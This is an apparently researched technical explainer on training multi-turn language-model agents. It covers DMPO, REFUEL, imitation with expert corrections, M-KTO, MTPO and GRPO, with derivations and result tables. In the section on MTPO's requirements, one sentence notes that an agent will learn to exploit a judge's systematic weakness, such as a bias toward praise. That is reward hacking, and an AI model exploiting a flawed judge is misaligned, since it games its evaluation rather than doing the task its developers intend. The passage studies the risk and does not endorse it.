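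The argument works when an agent can return to earlier states. If a driving agent's state is the car's position, the agent can drift to the edge of the lane and then steer back to the centre, where the expert often drives. A shopping agent could also return to a familiar state, by pressing the back button, if its state were only the page on its screen.

But Shi and colleagues define the state as the full history. If the agent opens the wrong product and goes back, its history still contains the wrong product. An expert who never opens that product never reaches this history or any continuation of it, so no later action can increase the overlap between the histories the agent and the expert reach.

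Three lines of algebra show why the penalty then reduces to a penalty on the policy at each turn, with DMPO's weights φ. The first line is the occupancy ratio from DMPO's derivation, the second averages it over the agent's visits, and the third collects all the terms that belong to the same turn:

log( d_π(sₜ, aₜ) / d_ref(sₜ, aₜ) ) = ρ(s₀, a₀) + … + ρ(sₜ, aₜ)

KL( d_π ‖ d_ref ) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ) × E Σₜ γᵗ [ ρ(s₀, a₀) + … + ρ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

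= E Σₜ φ(t, T) ρ(sₜ, aₜ) = E Σₜ φ(t, T) KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ) )

The last step holds because the log-ratio, averaged over the policy's actions in a state, is the KL divergence in that state. In the stop-or-go example with γ = 0.9, both ways of computing the penalty give 0.041 for the best policy. The result contains no term that rewards returning to the expert's path.

The stronger penalty on early turns remains, but its effect on early mistakes is ambiguous. A larger φ gives early actions larger gradients at the start of training, so the model may correct them sooner. At the optimum, however, a larger φ means a smaller change in log-ratio for the same difference in expected reward. If the fine-tuned agent tends to begin badly, the penalty discourages changes to its first action more than to any later one.

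DMPO also differs from the imitation methods that inspired it because its penalty keeps the agent's state visits close to those of the reference policy, rather than those of an expert. The reference policy is the fine-tuned agent, so even if states recurred, the penalty would pull the agent being trained towards the states that the fine-tuned agent usually visits, including those in which it usually fails.

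Redefining the state as the current page would not fix DMPO. An agent can reach a page by many routes, so the page's occupancy is a sum over all of them. The environment's probabilities then no longer cancel in the ratio, and the loss can't be computed from a single trajectory. DMPO is practical because each history can be reached by only one sequence of steps, but for the same reason, an agent that leaves a trajectory can't rejoin it.

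### How does REFUEL work?

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with a common way of training chatbots. Developers take multi-turn conversations from a dataset and train the model only on the final response, using the earlier turns as the prompt. An older model wrote those turns, but in use the trained model has to continue from its own, which may look quite different. This mismatch between the states in training and those in use is called covariate shift, and it makes imitation errors compound.

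REFUEL (Regressing the Relative Future), a method from Gao, Zhan and colleagues, samples new conversations from the current model πₙ in each iteration n. The model first talks to a user up to a randomly chosen turn, a step called the roll-in. From the resulting history s, it writes two responses, a and a′, and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model, a separate network that predicts how good people would find a text, then gives the complete conversations the scores r(τ) and r(τ′).

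The update solves a familiar problem in state s:

maximise over π:  E Qₙ(s, a) − β KL( π(·|s) ‖ πₙ(·|s) )

where Qₙ(s, a) is the expected final score if the model writes a and then continues as it currently does. As in DPO, comparing two responses to the same history removes the partition function Z(s):

β ρ(s, a) − β ρ(s, a′) = Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, a′)

Here πₙ replaces the reference policy in ρ. The user's random replies don't affect this cancellation, because they come after the two responses and Z depends only on what came before those responses.

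Nobody knows Qₙ, but the score of a finished conversation is an unbiased sample of it. REFUEL therefore fits the difference between the scores by least squares:

L = [ β ρ(s, a) − β ρ(s, a′) − ( r(τ) − r(τ′) ) ]²

The best least-squares prediction of a random quantity is its average, so lucky and unlucky replies average out over many pairs. In the earlier example of a gamble that usually gains 5 but sometimes loses 20, the summed preference loss trained the model to favour the gamble. REFUEL would fit the gamble's average of −5, so the model would learn to avoid it.

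Because REFUEL uses the size of the score difference, it can also learn from two conversations with equal scores, by training their log-ratios to be equal. DPO can't use such a pair because it has no winner.

A single pair is very noisy, however. If each continuation succeeds half the time, the difference between two outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.71, while the true effect of one response may be only a few hundredths. REFUEL runs only one continuation per response and relies on many pairs.

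One update does not solve the whole multi-turn problem, because Qₙ is calculated as if the model's later turns will not change. In the stop-or-go example with β = 1 and a uniform starting policy, "go" is at first worth only 0.5, the average of the two later rewards. The first update raises its probability to 62% and that of the better later option to 73%. "Go" is now worth 0.73, so the second update raises the two probabilities to 77% and 88%. Further updates move both towards 100%, whereas M-DPO's optimum stays at 65% and 73%. REFUEL penalises only the distance from the latest model, so the policy can keep moving away from its starting point as training continues. Developers who don't fully trust their reward model would have to limit the number of updates.

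### What does REFUEL guarantee?

Gao, Zhan and colleagues compare REFUEL with any other policy π* that satisfies two assumptions. First, the regression must succeed on average, with a mean squared error of at most δ for pairs that the current model itself generates. Second, the training data must cover what π* does. Let C_s be the largest factor by which π* visits any history more often than one of the trained models does, and let C_a be the corresponding factor for a response within a history. Both must be finite. If training starts from a uniformly random policy and uses a suitable β, then after N iterations at least one of the models falls short of π* in expected reward by no more than

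O( T √(1/N) + T √(C_s C_a δ) )

The bound contains T rather than T², which matches the improvement Ross and colleagues obtained by training an imitator on the states it reached itself. The reason is similar, since δ measures the error in conversations the current model produces.

But the coverage factors may grow quickly with the number of turns. Suppose π* writes some response twice as often as the current model at every turn. By the fifth turn, it reaches the corresponding history 2⁴ = 16 times as often, and C_s C_a is at least 32. Over 50 turns, the product would be about 10¹⁵. The guarantee therefore doesn't imply that REFUEL works equally well in long episodes. It is mainly useful for comparing REFUEL with policies already close to the trained models.

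The bound is also not very informative about the experiments, which ran only two iterations, so the first term is large, and began with a trained chat model instead of a random policy. It still explains why Gao, Zhan and colleagues collect new data at each iteration. A low regression error on conversations from an older model would not guarantee a low error on the new model's conversations.

The pairs also make the regression easier. The log-ratios only need to reproduce the differences between responses to the same history, so the model doesn't have to represent how promising each history is. Gao, Zhan and colleagues prove that, at least for a simple class of policies, this requirement is strictly weaker than a standard condition for natural policy gradient, a classical reinforcement learning method.

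### Five turns with a simulated user

In the main experiment, Gao, Zhan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks and general chat, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's dialogues with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts, separately for each of five turns.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won. REBEL is the single-turn version of REFUEL's regression loss. "Any turn" means training picked a random turn and continued both responses to the end.

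| Training | Histories from | Responses from | Trained on | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | dataset | dataset | last turn | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO | dataset | current model | last turn | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | dataset | current model | any turn | 57.4 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| DPO | current model | current model | last turn | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | dataset | current model | any turn | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
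| REBEL | current model | current model | last turn | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, first iteration | current model | current model | any turn | 54.6 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REFUEL, second iteration | current model | current model | any turn | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | – | – | – | 70.4 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Offline DPO averaged 45.8% and on-policy DPO 53.7%, but only part of this difference comes from covariate shift. Replacing the dataset's responses with the model's own raised the average by 5.9 points, and replacing the histories as well added another 2.0. Most of DPO's gain therefore came from having the model compare its own responses, rather than from having it continue its own conversations. With REBEL, the same two steps added 4.8 and 2.7 points.

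REFUEL uses the same loss as REBEL trained on any turn, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the histories. Using the current model's histories raised the average win rate from 54.2% to 56.6% and the win rate at the fifth turn from 54.6% to 58.6%. It did not help at the first turn, where the history is only the user's prompt and covariate shift cannot occur. One would expect this pattern if training on the model's own histories made errors accumulate less.

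Each win rate is based on 500 prompts and has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, which is large compared with some of these differences. This error also matters for the most striking claim, that an 8B model trained with REFUEL outperforms Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. The 8B model leads by 4.2 points at the fourth turn and 3.2 at the fifth, but the larger model is clearly ahead over the first two turns and on average.

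Gao, Zhan and colleagues also didn't test DPO on REFUEL's own data, which has histories from the current model and pairs at any turn. That test would show how much of REFUEL's remaining lead comes from the regression. When DPO and REBEL trained on the same kind of data from the current model, REBEL averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher, except that the two were practically equal when training used only the last turn on dataset histories. The baselines don't include the summed loss of ETO and M-DPO or the weighted loss of DMPO, so the experiment doesn't show how REFUEL compares with them.

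In a second experiment, the questions came from existing conversations and did not react to the model's answers. GPT-4 compared entire dialogues with those of the original model. On UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, and REBEL trained on the last turn of the model's own conversations won 73.4%. REBEL trained on any turn of the dataset's conversations won only 34.4%, which is worse than the original model. On Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues, the win rates were 82.8%, 80.2% and 78.6%, in the same order. Training on the model's own conversations therefore worked better than training on the dataset's even with fixed human questions, although real users would usually react to the answers.

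No people took part as users or judges in either experiment. Llama-3.1-70B may ask more predictable questions than a person would, and it rarely breaks off a conversation as an annoyed person might. GPT-4's judgments may not match users' preferences, and the reward model's scores don't fully match GPT-4's judgments. In the second experiment, the reward model gave its highest UltraInteract score to a version of REBEL that won only 70.4% of GPT-4's comparisons.

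Applying REFUEL to other agents also requires returning to an earlier state, because both continuations must begin from the same history. In a simulated chat, a developer only has to feed the model the old conversation again. For a coding agent, the developer must restore the files, either from a snapshot or by repeating the previous commands. On a live website or with a real customer, returning to an earlier state may be impossible.

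### How much do agents drift in practice?

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured covariate shift in coding agents, though after imitation rather than preference training. They compared an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with two student models of 7 and 32 billion parameters that had learned to imitate it. Each model attempted ten software problems 50 times. The researchers used an embedding model to convert the history at every turn into a vector, then measured the distance between the distributions of student and expert vectors.

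The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Two random samples of the expert's own attempts stayed close together throughout, so the students did drift away from the expert despite having imitated it. But a student that solves a problem correctly in a different way also moves away from the expert, so the distance is not a count of mistakes. And because the vectors represent full histories, they still include an early difference even if the agent later recovers.

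*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the gap during training. It measures the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter student and those of its teacher, in states the student reached by acting. Imitation first reduced the divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10 per token, but with more training data it rose to 0.126. With a version of DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

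In this version, a random draw determines whether the student or the teacher acts at each turn, and the teacher acts less often over time. The teacher labels every state either way. In on-policy distillation, the student always acts, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token that the student writes. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model resolved, out of the 466 that Li and colleagues could run.

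| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Imitation of successful teacher trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher alternate at random | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The last method beat imitation by 4.4 and 6.4 points for the two students. Each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the advantage is probably real, particularly since both students show it. This suggests that covariate shift lowers coding agents' scores by several percentage points, and that labels in the states the agent itself reaches recover some of that loss.

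Lauffer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with less work for the expert. The student began each task, and the expert took over at a random turn within the first 30 and finished it. They kept only successful trajectories and trained only on the expert's part. Before this training, their 32B student resolved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 full expert trajectories raised this to 36.0%, while training on 961 corrected trajectories and 961 full ones raised it to 39.0%. The best mixture reached 40.0%.

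On-policy data had the opposite effect when the student also supplied the actions to imitate. When Lauffer and colleagues included the student's part of the corrected trajectories in the loss, the result fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which erased almost all of the gain. Fine-tuning the 32B student on trajectories it had completed successfully on its own made it much worse.

M-DPO and SDPO, by contrast, did well with winners that the model had written itself. This may be partly because a preference loss compares each winner with a loser. If a habit such as rereading the same file appears equally often in both, the comparison doesn't favour it, whereas imitating successful trajectories reinforces it. Lauffer and colleagues found that leaving in the 3.6% of trajectories with obvious repetition lowered the same 40.0% to 36.4%, although all of those trajectories had passed the tests.

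Neither team trained an agent with a preference loss, so their results show that the problem exists but not whether ETO, DMPO or M-DPO reduces it. Researchers could find out by training agents from the same starting model with each loss, once on old pairs and once on fresh ones, and then repeating the turn-by-turn measurement. They would also need to record how often each agent recovers after a mistake, because distance from the expert doesn't measure this.

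More on-policy data isn't always better. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's own samples can help preference training even when their quality is poor, but that their value depends on the stage of training. It also warns that a teacher may give unreliable advice in histories written entirely by the student. Li and colleagues' early results fit this warning. After about 3,000 training samples, the student that always acted alone resolved 13% of a 100-issue subset of SWE-bench Verified, while the student that shared control with the teacher resolved 20%. A developer with a weak agent therefore has reason to start with the teacher mostly in control and give the agent more turns as it improves.

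## Which losses do without Bradley-Terry pairs?

M-KTO learns from single trajectories labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and it has done about as well as the paired losses with mathematics and coding agents. MTPO still compares conversations, but it drops the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that each one has a score. It beat reward-based training in simulated tutoring, but it needs new conversations at every update, a value network, and a judge that can compare two whole conversations.

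### What a pairwise loss takes for granted

M-DPO and similar losses need a good and a bad trajectory for the same task. A company that asks customers to rate their chats has no such pairs, because each customer has only one conversation about each problem. Even when tasks can be retried freely, some yield no pair. In the first round of Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, six attempts per problem produced a correct solution for only 60% of the problems. Twelve attempts raised this to 83%, and thirty to 92.5%. M-DPO's final score on MATH was 49.2% with six attempts and 51.2% with either twelve or thirty.

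The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that every trajectory has a score. Suppose a tutoring agent can hold three conversations, A, B and C, and the judges fall into three equal groups.

| Judges who care most about | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Patience | C | A | B |

Judges can each be consistent and still form a cycle as a group. Suppose two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle. Under Bradley-Terry, a win rate of two thirds requires a score difference of log 2 = 0.693, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but they always add up to zero.

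The scores a model fits to the cycle depend on which pairs the developer collected. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. If the data have no comparisons between A and C, the model predicts from the other two pairs that A beats C 80% of the time, but the true figure is 33%.

An agent that always holds conversation A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with an agent that always holds C. An agent that chooses each of the three conversations a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Its policy is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no other policy beats it on average. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided population better. They describe a similar cycle in which each of three groups has an opinion about only one pair of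 answers. If one group shrinks from a third of the judges to 30%, a policy that simply maximises the Bradley-Terry reward gives the same answer every time, while the equilibrium shifts only from equal thirds to giving the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time.

Cycles can't arise when a program scores each trajectory with a number, as in WebShop or a test suite. They are mainly a concern when people or language models judge conversations.

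### M-KTO: one trajectory at a time

M-KTO is the multi-turn form of KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. It compares each trajectory's summed log-ratio with a baseline z₀. With equal weights for good and bad trajectories, which is what Xiong and colleagues used, the loss for one trajectory is

L = 1 − σ( β Σₜ ρ(sₜ, aₜ) − β z₀ ) if the trajectory is good

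L = 1 − σ( β z₀ − β Σₜ ρ(sₜ, aₜ) ) if it is bad

z₀ = E Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ) )

z₀ is the summed log-ratio, averaged over the current model's own trajectories. Training treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Xiong and colleagues print β twice in the first two lines, but it appears only once in the formula here, as it does in the version by Yu and colleagues, who add an entropy term to the same loss.

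M-KTO's gradient is largest for trajectories near the baseline and shrinks with distance from it in either direction, so a mislabelled trajectory far from the baseline has little influence. DPO's gradient, by contrast, is largest for trajectories that the model gets badly wrong.

Xiong and colleagues justify M-KTO with the result behind M-DPO. If replies are deterministic, the scaled sum of log-ratios at the optimum equals u(τ) − V(s₀), whatever the number of turns, so length causes no bias in principle. In M-DPO, V(s₀) cancels because both trajectories in a pair begin with the same task. M-KTO has no pairs, so V(s₀) remains. Suppose the reference policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, the optimal sum for a correct solution is 0.065 on the easy problem and 0.841 on the hard one, yet M-KTO compares both with the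 same z₀. A separate baseline for each task would remove V(s₀), but a correct solution would still lie 0.04 above its baseline on the easy problem and 0.77 on the hard one, because the optimal policy solves the first 96% of the time and the second 23%.

Training can still exploit differences in trajectory length. If the failures in a dataset have 20 turns and the successes five, lowering every log-ratio by 0.1 changes a failure's sum by −2 and a success's by only −0.5, which reduces the total loss. A developer using M-DPO could prevent this by pairing trajectories of equal length. With M-KTO, the lengths of good and bad trajectories would have to balance over the whole dataset. Shared opening turns also don't cancel exactly in M-KTO, because the good and bad trajectories push them in opposite directions with different strengths.

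The table compares single-turn KTO with M-KTO in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, then on MATH. Single-turn KTO includes the interpreter's tokens in its loss, while M-KTO masks them.

| Model | Single-turn KTO | M-KTO | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 80.6 / 49.0 | 82.1 / 49.5 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 80.2 / 48.6 | 81.6 / 49.6 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
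| Mistral-7B | 81.3 / 46.3 | 81.7 / 46.7 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.4 / 52.9 | 86.1 / 54.5 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

M-DPO beats M-KTO in six of the eight comparisons and ties in one, but its average lead is only 0.7 points, and most of that comes from the first model. The order was reversed for coding agents when Yu and colleagues trained four models with the paired and unpaired versions of their entropy-enhanced loss. With a single attempt per issue, the unpaired version was ahead in six of eight comparisons and tied in one. Its largest lead was with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which resolved 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues, against 49.8% with the paired version. The choice between paired and unpaired losses therefore seems to matter little for accuracy, but M-KTO needs less memory because a training step doesn't have to load two long trajectories together.

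Neither result shows how well M-KTO works on unpaired data, because Xiong and colleagues drew one correct and one wrong attempt for each problem, as they did for M-DPO. Every problem was therefore equally represented among the correct and wrong attempts. In customer ratings, easy requests would supply most of the good conversations and hard requests most of the bad ones, and a shared baseline should do worst on data like that.

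### MTPO: a game between two copies of the agent

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), which learns from comparisons without giving each conversation a score. A judge takes two complete conversations and returns P(τ ≻ τ′), the probability that the first is better. Its preferences may be cyclic and need only be symmetric, so that swapping the conversations turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3.

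Averaging over the conversations that two policies produce gives P(π ≻ π′), the rate at which π beats π′. Each side also pays for departing from the reference policy:

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

where each KL term adds up the penalties over all turns. This defines a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Shani and colleagues prove that it has exactly one Nash equilibrium and that both players use the same policy there. A developer therefore needs to train only one model, which plays against itself.

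To improve single turns, the agent must know how each one affects the final verdict. Shani and colleagues define a preference-based Q-function for this purpose:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E [ P(τ ≻ π′) − β Σₖ KL( π(·|sₖ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₖ) ) ],  with k from t to the last turn

Here τ is a conversation that passes through sₜ and aₜ, after which π continues it to the end. The opponent π′ starts from the beginning and may never reach sₜ. This asymmetry is deliberate, because a good answer at turn five helps little if the whole conversation still loses to one that diverged at turn one.

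Each update then changes the policy in every state:

πₙ₊₁(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(βηₙ) × πₙ(a|s)^(1 − βηₙ) × exp( ηₙ Qₙ(s, a) )

where ηₙ is the step size and Qₙ measures the current policy against itself. This is a form of mirror descent, a method that takes small steps and measures their size by KL divergence. The last factor favours actions that win, and the first two keep the new policy near the reference and the current model. In the tutoring example, an agent that holds conversation A 60% of the time and the others 20% each has expected win rates of 0.50 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.57 for C. The update moves it towards C, which beats the conversation it now overuses.

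### Random replies and risky actions

MTPO handles random replies correctly because Q averages over everything the user might say next. Its update therefore doesn't include the luck term C, which biases M-DPO in such conversations. MTPO compares actions only with others that have the same history, and it rescales their probabilities to sum to one in each state.

This doesn't make the agent cautious. The earlier gamble, which usually gains 5 but sometimes loses 20, wins about 60% of comparisons with the safe action but loses reward on average. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, an agent at MTPO's equilibrium takes the gamble 72% of the time. That is correct under MTPO's objective, which counts wins and ignores their size. M-DPO also favours the gamble, but this is an error because its objective is expected reward. Developers who care about rare but severe failures need a loss that uses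 the size of the reward, as REFUEL does.

### How fast does it converge?

Shani and colleagues prove that with step size ηₙ = 2/(β(n + 2)), the policy after n updates satisfies

KL( π* ‖ πₙ ) ≤ 32 T B² / ( β² (n + 1) )

where π* is the equilibrium, T the number of turns and B a bound on the size of Q. The result covers the latest policy. Many methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, while the current one may keep circling the equilibrium. Storing and mixing many old language models would be impractical.

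The bound is very pessimistic as a forecast of training time. With ten turns, β = 0.1 and B = 1, it guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after 320,000 updates. B may also be much larger, because the paper only guarantees that B is at most the larger of 1 and 4βT log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest nonzero probability that the reference policy gives to any action. An action is a whole turn of text, which can easily have a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the upper limit on B in this example is then above 900. The proof also assumes exact values of Q and a separately adjustable policy for every history.

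MTPO grew out of Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm for single responses. Nash-MD's opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference, with probabilities proportional to πₙ^(1 − βηₙ) × π_ref^(βηₙ). The corresponding bound is 8/(β²(n + 1)), which doesn't depend on p_min. In a test on summaries with PaLM 2 as judge, a policy trained against a mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the reference beat one trained purely against itself 59% of the time and one trained only against the reference 84% of the time. Shani and colleagues extend the mixture opponent to conversations in a variant called MTPO-τ.

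Other researchers had already described learning from preferences as a Markov game, in which two players act repeatedly and their moves change a shared state. Munos and colleagues report that Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) reduced the search for an equilibrium to a special, factored class of such games with restricted policies. MTPO's game can be written in the same form. The state is the pair of unfinished conversations, and each player sees and changes only its own. The players never interact before the verdict, so each faces an ordinary decision process once the opponent's policy is fixed, and a Q-function for one player is therefore enough.

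### Tutoring and selling cars

Shani and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student without knowing in advance how the student prefers to learn. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original dialogues, and the researchers trained small T5 models on them to play both roles. They then asked Gemini to compare pairs of conversations for qualities such as clarity and encouragement, and trained the judge on Gemini's answers.

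The main baseline was multi-turn RLHF, which fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons of whole conversations and then maximises that reward with nearly the same update as MTPO. The single-turn baselines learned from comparisons of two responses at the same point in a conversation. In one version the labeller saw only the responses so far, and in the other it saw both conversations continued to the end. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, as judged by another language model, Flan-T5 XL.

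| Training | Against fine-tuned only | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, single responses | 83.6 | 39.9 |
| Nash-MD, single responses | 65.3 | 32.8 |
| RLHF, responses continued to the end | 80.3 | 40.8 |
| Nash-MD, responses continued to the end | 67.6 | 45.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | – |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 56.7 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 58.8 |

Whole conversations gave better results than single turns. Shani and colleagues suggest that the effect of one response on a conversation is hard to judge. A chatbot's request for more details, for instance, may look worse than a direct answer until one sees what follows. Continuing both responses to the end should solve this problem, but the labels become outdated as training proceeds because they describe an older policy. REFUEL avoids this by collecting new continuations in each iteration.

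With Gemini Ultra as the judge, MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF in 71% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter agent and in 86% with a 3-billion-parameter one. It beat single-turn RLHF in 72% of comparisons with the smaller agent and in 93% or 95% with the larger one, depending on which of two inconsistent entries in the paper is right. Gemini also supplied the training preferences, so these figures measure how well each method learned to satisfy Gemini's preferences, which Shani and colleagues say was the goal.

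It is less clear that MTPO won because it can represent cycles. The eight models in the Flan-T5 comparison can be ranked from best to worst without contradiction. Their win rates still don't fit one score per model. If they did, the first and fifth rows would imply that multi-turn RLHF beats single-response RLHF 42% of the time, but it won 60%. However, averages over many conversations can deviate this way even if each conversation has a score. MTPO's advantage may instead come from always comparing the agent with its current self, while the reward model in RLHF stays fixed and reflects the conversations it was trained on.

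The second environment, Car Dealer, supports this explanation because cycles are impossible there. The agent tries to sell a car for as much as possible, and the researchers generated preferences from the sale prices with the Bradley-Terry model. The scores below are averages over five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.2 to ±0.3.

| Source of feedback | Reward-based training | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
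| True prices, or preferences computed from them | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Model trained on preference data | 53.2 | 58.6 |

With true feedback, MTPO came close to ordinary reinforcement learning despite seeing only preferences, but it was measurably worse. With learned feedback it did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the paper understates this gap of 5.4 by calling it slight. Shani and colleagues suspect that a model that compares two conversations generalises better than one that scores them separately. They may be right, but MTPO also did better with the learned judge than with the true one, which the theory does not explain. Some of the difference may therefore come from details of training.

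### What MTPO requires

A judge for MTPO has to read two conversations at once, which is easy for short tutoring sessions. But the coding agents of Yu and colleagues may produce up to 131,072 tokens per attempt, so a judge would have to read up to twice as many. Coding tasks usually have tests that make such a judge unnecessary, but long open-ended tasks without a reliable score would need one. If the judge has a systematic weakness, such as a bias toward praise, the agent will learn to exploit it, as it would with a reward model.

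MTPO also can't learn from a fixed dataset of conversations alone. At each update, the agent holds two new conversations for every prompt, so it needs a user who is always available, which in practice means a simulated one. Shani and colleagues report that a training step, which covers one ten-turn episode, takes about ten seconds on 16 of Google's AI chips with models of at most 3 billion parameters. M-KTO can train on stored conversations, except for the samples it needs for z₀.

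The algorithm still has to train a value network, which predicts from the history how likely the agent is to win, net of the penalty. Training credits each turn with the change in that prediction. Shani and colleagues have the network produce one number per turn. They also leave out the term that keeps each new policy close to the last one and rely on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy for stability, so the algorithm they tested differs slightly from the one in the proof. Nash-MD needs no value network because a policy's expected win rate against itself is always ½, which can serve as the baseline. The same constant would work on average for conversations, but every turn would then receive the same credit for the result of the final comparison, and the updates would be noisier.

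## How do policy-gradient losses weight turns and long trajectories?

Policy-gradient losses contain no partition function because they use the reward from the environment instead of recovering it from log-ratios. Developers still have to choose how much long trajectories count and which turns get credit. If the loss averages over tokens, a long failure can count four times as much as a short success. Giving every trajectory equal weight helped agents on household tasks, where failures are much longer than successes, but had mixed effects in a simulated shop. Crediting each turn separately has also raised scores, though the method that does this most carefully needs far more sampling.

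### GRPO for agents

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains an agent by comparing several of its own attempts at the same task. The current model makes K attempts, and the environment gives attempt i a reward rᵢ. The advantage of an attempt measures how much better it did than the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the success has an advantage of 1.5 and each failure has −0.5. Training raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Such attempts would also yield no preference pair.

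For each token, GRPO maximises

min( w Aᵢ, clip(w) Aᵢ ),  with w = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the model that made the attempts and clip(w) keeps w within fixed limits, often 0.8 and 1.2. With these limits, once a token from a successful attempt has become 1.2 times as probable, raising its probability further brings no gain.

DPO needs Z(s) because its derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy. GRPO only needs the direction in which to change the present policy, which the gradient of the expected reward supplies:

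∇ E r(τ) = E [ r(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The environment's replies don't appear in the sum, since their probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters. Random replies cause no bias in this formula, because the expectation already averages over them. Subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged but can make individual estimates less noisy, which is why GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

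However, dividing by the standard deviation can make GRPO ignore the size of gains and losses, as preference losses do. In the earlier example, a gamble gains 5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 20, while a safe action earns 0. If a group contains one attempt of each kind, the better attempt gets an advantage of 0.71 and the worse one gets −0.71, whether the gamble gained 5 or lost 20. With groups of two, GRPO therefore favours the gamble because it wins more often than it loses. With groups of eight and a uniform starting policy, 83% of groups contain at least one losing gamble, and the average update lowers the gamble's probability.

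### A short success and a long failure

In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) give an example of two attempts by the same model at one ALFWorld task. One succeeded in 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and the other failed at the 50-turn limit after 6,446 tokens. The table shows each attempt's share of the loss under three rules.

| Rule | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 20.5% | 79.5% |
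| Average over all turns | 21.9% | 78.1% |
| Equal weight per trajectory | 50% | 50% |

Length can also distort the advantages. Long histories take a lot of compute to process, so some developers split each trajectory into one training example per turn, each with a shortened history. If they then compute the group's mean reward over these examples, longer trajectories count more. In a group with a 50-turn failure (reward 0) and a 14-turn success (reward 1), the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.22.

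Zhang and colleagues correct each distortion separately. Their outcome correction counts every trajectory once when computing the mean and standard deviation. Their mass correction averages the loss over the tokens of each trajectory, then over trajectories. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) already defines the loss for its mathematics agent this way, so the corrections partly restore a common form of GRPO that splitting the trajectories had changed.

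The two distortions nearly offset each other in this example. The next table shows each attempt's advantage multiplied by its share of the loss, under token averaging and under equal weighting, for a group of only these two attempts.

| Version | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.38 | −0.42 |
| Outcome correction only | +0.15 | −0.56 |
| Mass correction only | +0.94 | −0.26 |
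| Both | +0.35 | −0.35 |

Without any correction, the low mean gives the success a large advantage, 1.875, and the failure a smaller negative one, −0.525. This difference makes up for the success's small share of the tokens. Correcting only the mean removes this compensation, so the update mostly lowers the probability of the failure's actions.

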